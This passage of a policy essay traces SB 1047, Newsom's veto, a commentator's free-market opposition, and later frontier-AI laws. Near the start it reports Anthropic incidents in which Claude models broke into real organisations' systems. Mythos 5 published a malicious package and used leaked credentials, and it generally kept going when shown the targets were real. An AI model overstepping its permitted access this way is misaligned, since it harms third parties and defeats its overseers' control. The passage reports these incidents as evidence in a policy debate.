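Anthropic's assessment of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, is less reassuring. In its *System Card* (2026), published on 22 September, the company treats the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers synthesizing known weapons. It judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons, because weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human expertise. Anthropic released the model with extra biological safeguards.

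This is a company's judgement about capability. It does not show that anyone has built a weapon with Opus 5.5, or could, and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. The bill's exception for information available elsewhere might also have covered some of the information a model could give about older weapons. But the company now considers the danger serious enough to restrict a commercial product, so "entirely theoretical" no longer describes that danger well.

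The clearest evidence that models can do harm nobody asked for came from cybersecurity tests. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

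Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic had not anticipated the problem in its testing before release.

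There are good reasons not to draw broad conclusions from this. The models had been given a hacking exercise and were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise, and it reported nothing close to mass casualties or $500 million of damage. But the configuration error is not the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access.

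A model breaking into real systems without a person supervising each step is an early, small-scale version of the autonomous harm that SB 1047 described. The bill's requirement to assess a model before use might not have prevented such a break-in, because it did not apply while a developer was still evaluating the model. But the duties that began before training would already have applied.

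## The wider opposition, Newsom's veto and Czerniawski's response

Most of the large companies that SB 1047 would have regulated opposed it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. Google, Meta and Microsoft also sent lawmakers long letters, in which they said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

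The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that OpenAI objected partly because it thought the federal government was better placed to act on national security risks, such as the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Czerniawski also preferred federal to state action, but in 2024 he opposed what the federal government had done. Americans for Prosperity (AFP) was fighting both President Biden's executive order and the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule. Nothing Czerniawski published that year suggests that he would have welcomed a federal version of SB 1047.

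Business groups varied in how much regulation they would accept. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for the veto, but its president, Jennifer Barrera, also called regulatory efforts to promote AI safety "critical" and expected work on new standards in 2025. Czerniawski has not gone that far. Chamber of Progress, which represents technology companies, claimed in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill favoured large firms because it treated frontier models more strictly than derivative ones. This is roughly backwards, since large firms train most frontier models and startups more often adapt them.

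Understanding AI reported that Wiener went to Y Combinator's headquarters in July 2024 to defend the bill before a sceptical audience, where he insisted that he supported open source. Czerniawski and Burns later shared the concern for open models and small firms expressed by venture capital firms, which invest in startups. They didn't repeat Andreessen Horowitz's claim that early-stage startups would cross the bill's $100 million threshold.

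### Free-market groups and California Democrats

Czerniawski's closest allies were the free-market institutes, though they did not all oppose the bill for the same reason. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech*, written while the bill was before the Assembly, attacked it as a favour to the largest companies and warned that AI could become a tool for "entrenching the power of established tech elites". In 2025, Czerniawski made a similar argument about state AI laws in general, saying that new companies lack the lawyers that big companies have to cope with them.

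This worry fits SB 1047 poorly, though it is reasonable about a law that applies to everyone. The final bill put its duties on the few developers that could spend $100 million on a training run, and several of the firms that were supposed to benefit were lobbying against it. After the veto, the nonprofit Accountable Tech called Newsom's decision "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies", so the bill's supporters and opponents both claimed to be against the same firms.

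The Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill had less in common with Czerniawski. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren praised the veto but said that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should handle the issue. She opposed the bill's framework without opposing such frameworks in general. Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for recognising a responsibility to help small entrepreneurs and academics, "not big tech", to dominate. Czerniawski presumably shared her concern for small entrepreneurs.

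Neither Czerniawski nor AFP signed the coalition letters of June and August 2024, and no letter from AFP itself about SB 1047 has been found. AFP may still have lobbied against the bill without publishing anything. California's lobbying disclosures could show whether it did.

He signed such a letter in late 2024, when he and AFP's Texas director, Genevieve Collins, joined 22 others in opposing a draft Texas AI law. The signatories of R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI* included his former employer, the Libertas Institute, and his future one, the Consumer Choice Center. They objected that the draft gave open-source projects too little protection and that its compliance costs would fall hardest on small businesses, which are also the two main practical objections to SB 1047. They compared the draft to "regulatory models from states like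 California and Colorado" but did not name SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected first that the bill chose which models to regulate by their training cost and the amount of computing used. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, or more so.

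This criticism applied to the bill, because a model that was cheap to train from scratch would have stayed outside the law no matter how dangerous it turned out to be. The obvious remedy is to cover more models, including some from small developers, but most of the bill's opponents wanted the opposite. Newsom did not say how the state could identify dangerous small models without making many more companies test theirs.

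His second objection was that the bill ignored how people would use a model, including whether it was working in a high-risk setting, making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He said the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Considering use makes sense for some harms, since the same model may be harmless when it summarises meetings and harmful when it screens job applicants. It works less well for the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because someone looking for help with a biological weapon could ask an ordinary chatbot.

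Newsom also made the duties sound more pervasive than they were. A developer would have had to write one protocol for a model and test the model against it, not seek approval for each use. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That slightly understates the bill, which would also have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

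The rest of the message reads almost like a case for legislation. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and called for proactive guardrails and severe consequences for bad actors. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security, a view close to OpenAI's. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

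Newsom wanted better evidence first. He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was preparing, and to his own agencies' studies of how AI might threaten critical infrastructure. The technology think tank ITIF also thought the bill lacked a basis in evidence. Its *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024) called the veto "the right decision for California's digital economy". Senator Scott Wiener, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations".

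### How Czerniawski read the veto

No record has been found of Czerniawski commenting on the veto in the weeks after it. The most likely occasion was the 15 October 2024 episode of AFP's podcast, American Potential, in which he and Thomas Kimbrell of the AFP Foundation discussed AI regulation. According to its published description, the episode covered Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, competition with China and the need for Congress, rather than the president, to lead on AI. The description mentions neither SB 1047 nor Newsom, though either may have come up in the conversation.

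Czerniawski responded almost six months after the veto, in the comment that he and Burns sent to the White House on behalf of Americans for Prosperity in March 2025. They called SB 1047 "an extraordinarily bad proposal" that would have created a massive bureaucracy to oversee AI. About the veto, they wrote only that Newsom, "to his credit", had recognised the legislature's "deeply flawed approach" and vetoed the bill.

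This fairly describes what Newsom rejected. He said the bill was not the best approach, and he shared Burns and Czerniawski's worry about holding back innovation. They also partly agreed on what a better law would consider. Burns and Czerniawski wanted "use-case oriented" rules focused on harm, while Newsom wanted to know where and how people were using a system.

But Burns and Czerniawski's praise leaves out most of what Newsom wrote in his veto message, which they cited in a footnote. He called the bill well-intentioned, and he only described its Board of Frontier Models and did not complain about bureaucracy. He wanted safeguards in place before a disaster, whereas Burns and Czerniawski preferred enforcement afterwards.

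Czerniawski would probably also have opposed a California law that followed the logic of Newsom's veto message. Just before turning to California, he and Burns criticised Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems, quoting Governor Jared Polis's own misgivings about signing it. That law regulates AI according to the kind of decision it helps to make, which is much closer to what Newsom said he wanted than SB 1047 was.

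### From a "learning period" to federal preemption

In the same comment, Burns and Czerniawski proposed a moratorium as a "learning period" but did not say how long it should last or exactly whose rules it should stop. They probably had state laws in mind, since their example was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred state and local taxes on internet access. Congress made that ban permanent in 2016, and they praised Congress for doing so, which makes the act an awkward example of a pause for learning.

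Twelve days later Czerniawski testified in Texas on HB 149, a narrower successor to the draft he had opposed in the coalition letter. Czerniawski (2025) thanked the sponsor for removing "many onerous and problematic provisions" and focusing on the government's own use of AI, but asked the committee not to advance the bill as it stood. His main objection was on free speech grounds. The bill treated political viewpoint as a protected characteristic and would have stopped social media companies from using AI for some kinds of content moderation. He argued that this conflicted with *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court recognised that platforms have editorial discretion.

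This criticism is much more careful than anything he wrote about SB 1047. He cited particular sections, explained the legal conflict and named the laws he would prefer. These were "right to compute" proposals in Montana and New Hampshire, which would limit how far the state can restrict computing, and Utah's regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under relaxed rules. He did not object in principle to states passing AI laws, provided the laws restrained regulators.

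Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 on 22 June 2025. In the signing statement printed with the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), he noted that federal law might stop states from enforcing AI rules. Czerniawski seems to have accepted the result. Later that year, in an article on an Ohio bill, Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea*, he listed Texas among the states with "lighter-touch, innovation-friendly frameworks", without mentioning that he had opposed the Texas bill in March.

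In the Ohio article, Czerniawski also cited *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a 1990s dispute over encryption software, for the principle that computer code can be protected speech. He and Burns had cited no case when they warned that restrictions on open-source AI would invite a First Amendment challenge. *Bernstein* supports a right to publish a model's weights only by analogy, because a person wrote the encryption code, whereas a training process produces the weights.

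R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that a provision in Congress's 2025 budget bill would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the provision would almost certainly have prevented California from enforcing it. The Senate removed the provision from the bill.

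Czerniawski called that a mistake in *An important new AI battle is just beginning* (Washington Examiner, 4 July 2025), three days after he joined the Consumer Choice Center. He objected to letting two large states, New York and California, impose "onerous regulatory regimes" on everyone else, and warned that businesses would spend money on lawyers instead of research. He described the provision as a "temporary pause", though ten years is a long time in a field that changes this quickly.

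He then asked Congress for a law that "preempts state AI model regulations", sets clear national standards and includes a sandbox. Such a law would override state measures like SB 1047. He also wanted it to protect consumers adequately from harm, but he did not say whether its standards should include safety tests for frontier models, so it is hard to tell whether he wanted federal rules to replace state ones or wanted few rules at all.

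His tone towards the states hardened over the year. The Ohio article refers to a "plethora of insane proposals" from them. When President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, Czerniawski objected to letting "four politically homogenous states" set standards for the whole country. Consumer Choice Center's *American AI Leadership Requires a National Framework* identifies the four as New York, California, Colorado and Illinois, which produced nearly a quarter of the year's roughly 1,100 state AI bills. He also recognised the limits of an executive order, which he called "a bridge" to legislation. That is consistent with his criticism of Biden for bypassing Congress, although he welcomed Trump's order and had condemned Biden's.

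In 2026 Czerniawski praised the White House's proposed framework for federal AI law, saying in the Consumer Choice Center's *Consumers Win with White House's National AI Policy Framework* that it struck "the right balance" between states' rights and the federal role. He predicted that new consumer AI products would be "brought to a halt" if a few "regressive anti-tech states" adopted excessive regulations.

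### SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois

By then California had a law on frontier models. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts to draw up a policy framework, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53. The Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Newsom signed the final bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The Office of the Governor of California promised in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law would both protect public safety and support innovation.

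According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out the most contested parts of SB 1047: the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the annual audit.

Yet SB 53 still uses size to decide which models it covers. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 in 2024 was its use of size and cost. His signing of SB 53 suggests he could accept such a threshold when the duties attached to it were lighter, and makes Czerniawski's account of the veto look even more partial.

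Some of SB 1047's opponents were no happier with SB 53. *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy*, a newsletter article on California's new AI laws, quotes Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, who said that SB 53 put startups at a disadvantage and that lawmakers should target harmful uses through consumer protection law. OpenAI's Chris Lehane again argued for a national approach. The R Street Institute, one of Czerniawski's closest allies, took up the national security argument in *AI Policy Contagion* (March 2026), saying that federal officials should deal with frontier risks because they have more information and the necessary security clearances. This position accepts more of the case for government involvement than Czerniawski has in public.

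In December 2025 New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the state's RAISE Act with wording almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators accepted SB 53 as the base but negotiated some stronger provisions, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, the same deadline as SB 1047. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

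Czerniawski is not known to have commented on any of these three laws by name. He has argued more generally that differing state rules will create a costly patchwork, but New York reduced that problem for frontier developers by copying most of California's text. Illinois requires audits and New York sets a shorter deadline, though a company could meet both requirements by following the stricter rule everywhere. His other complaint, that a few large states end up setting policy for the whole country, becomes stronger as more states copy California.
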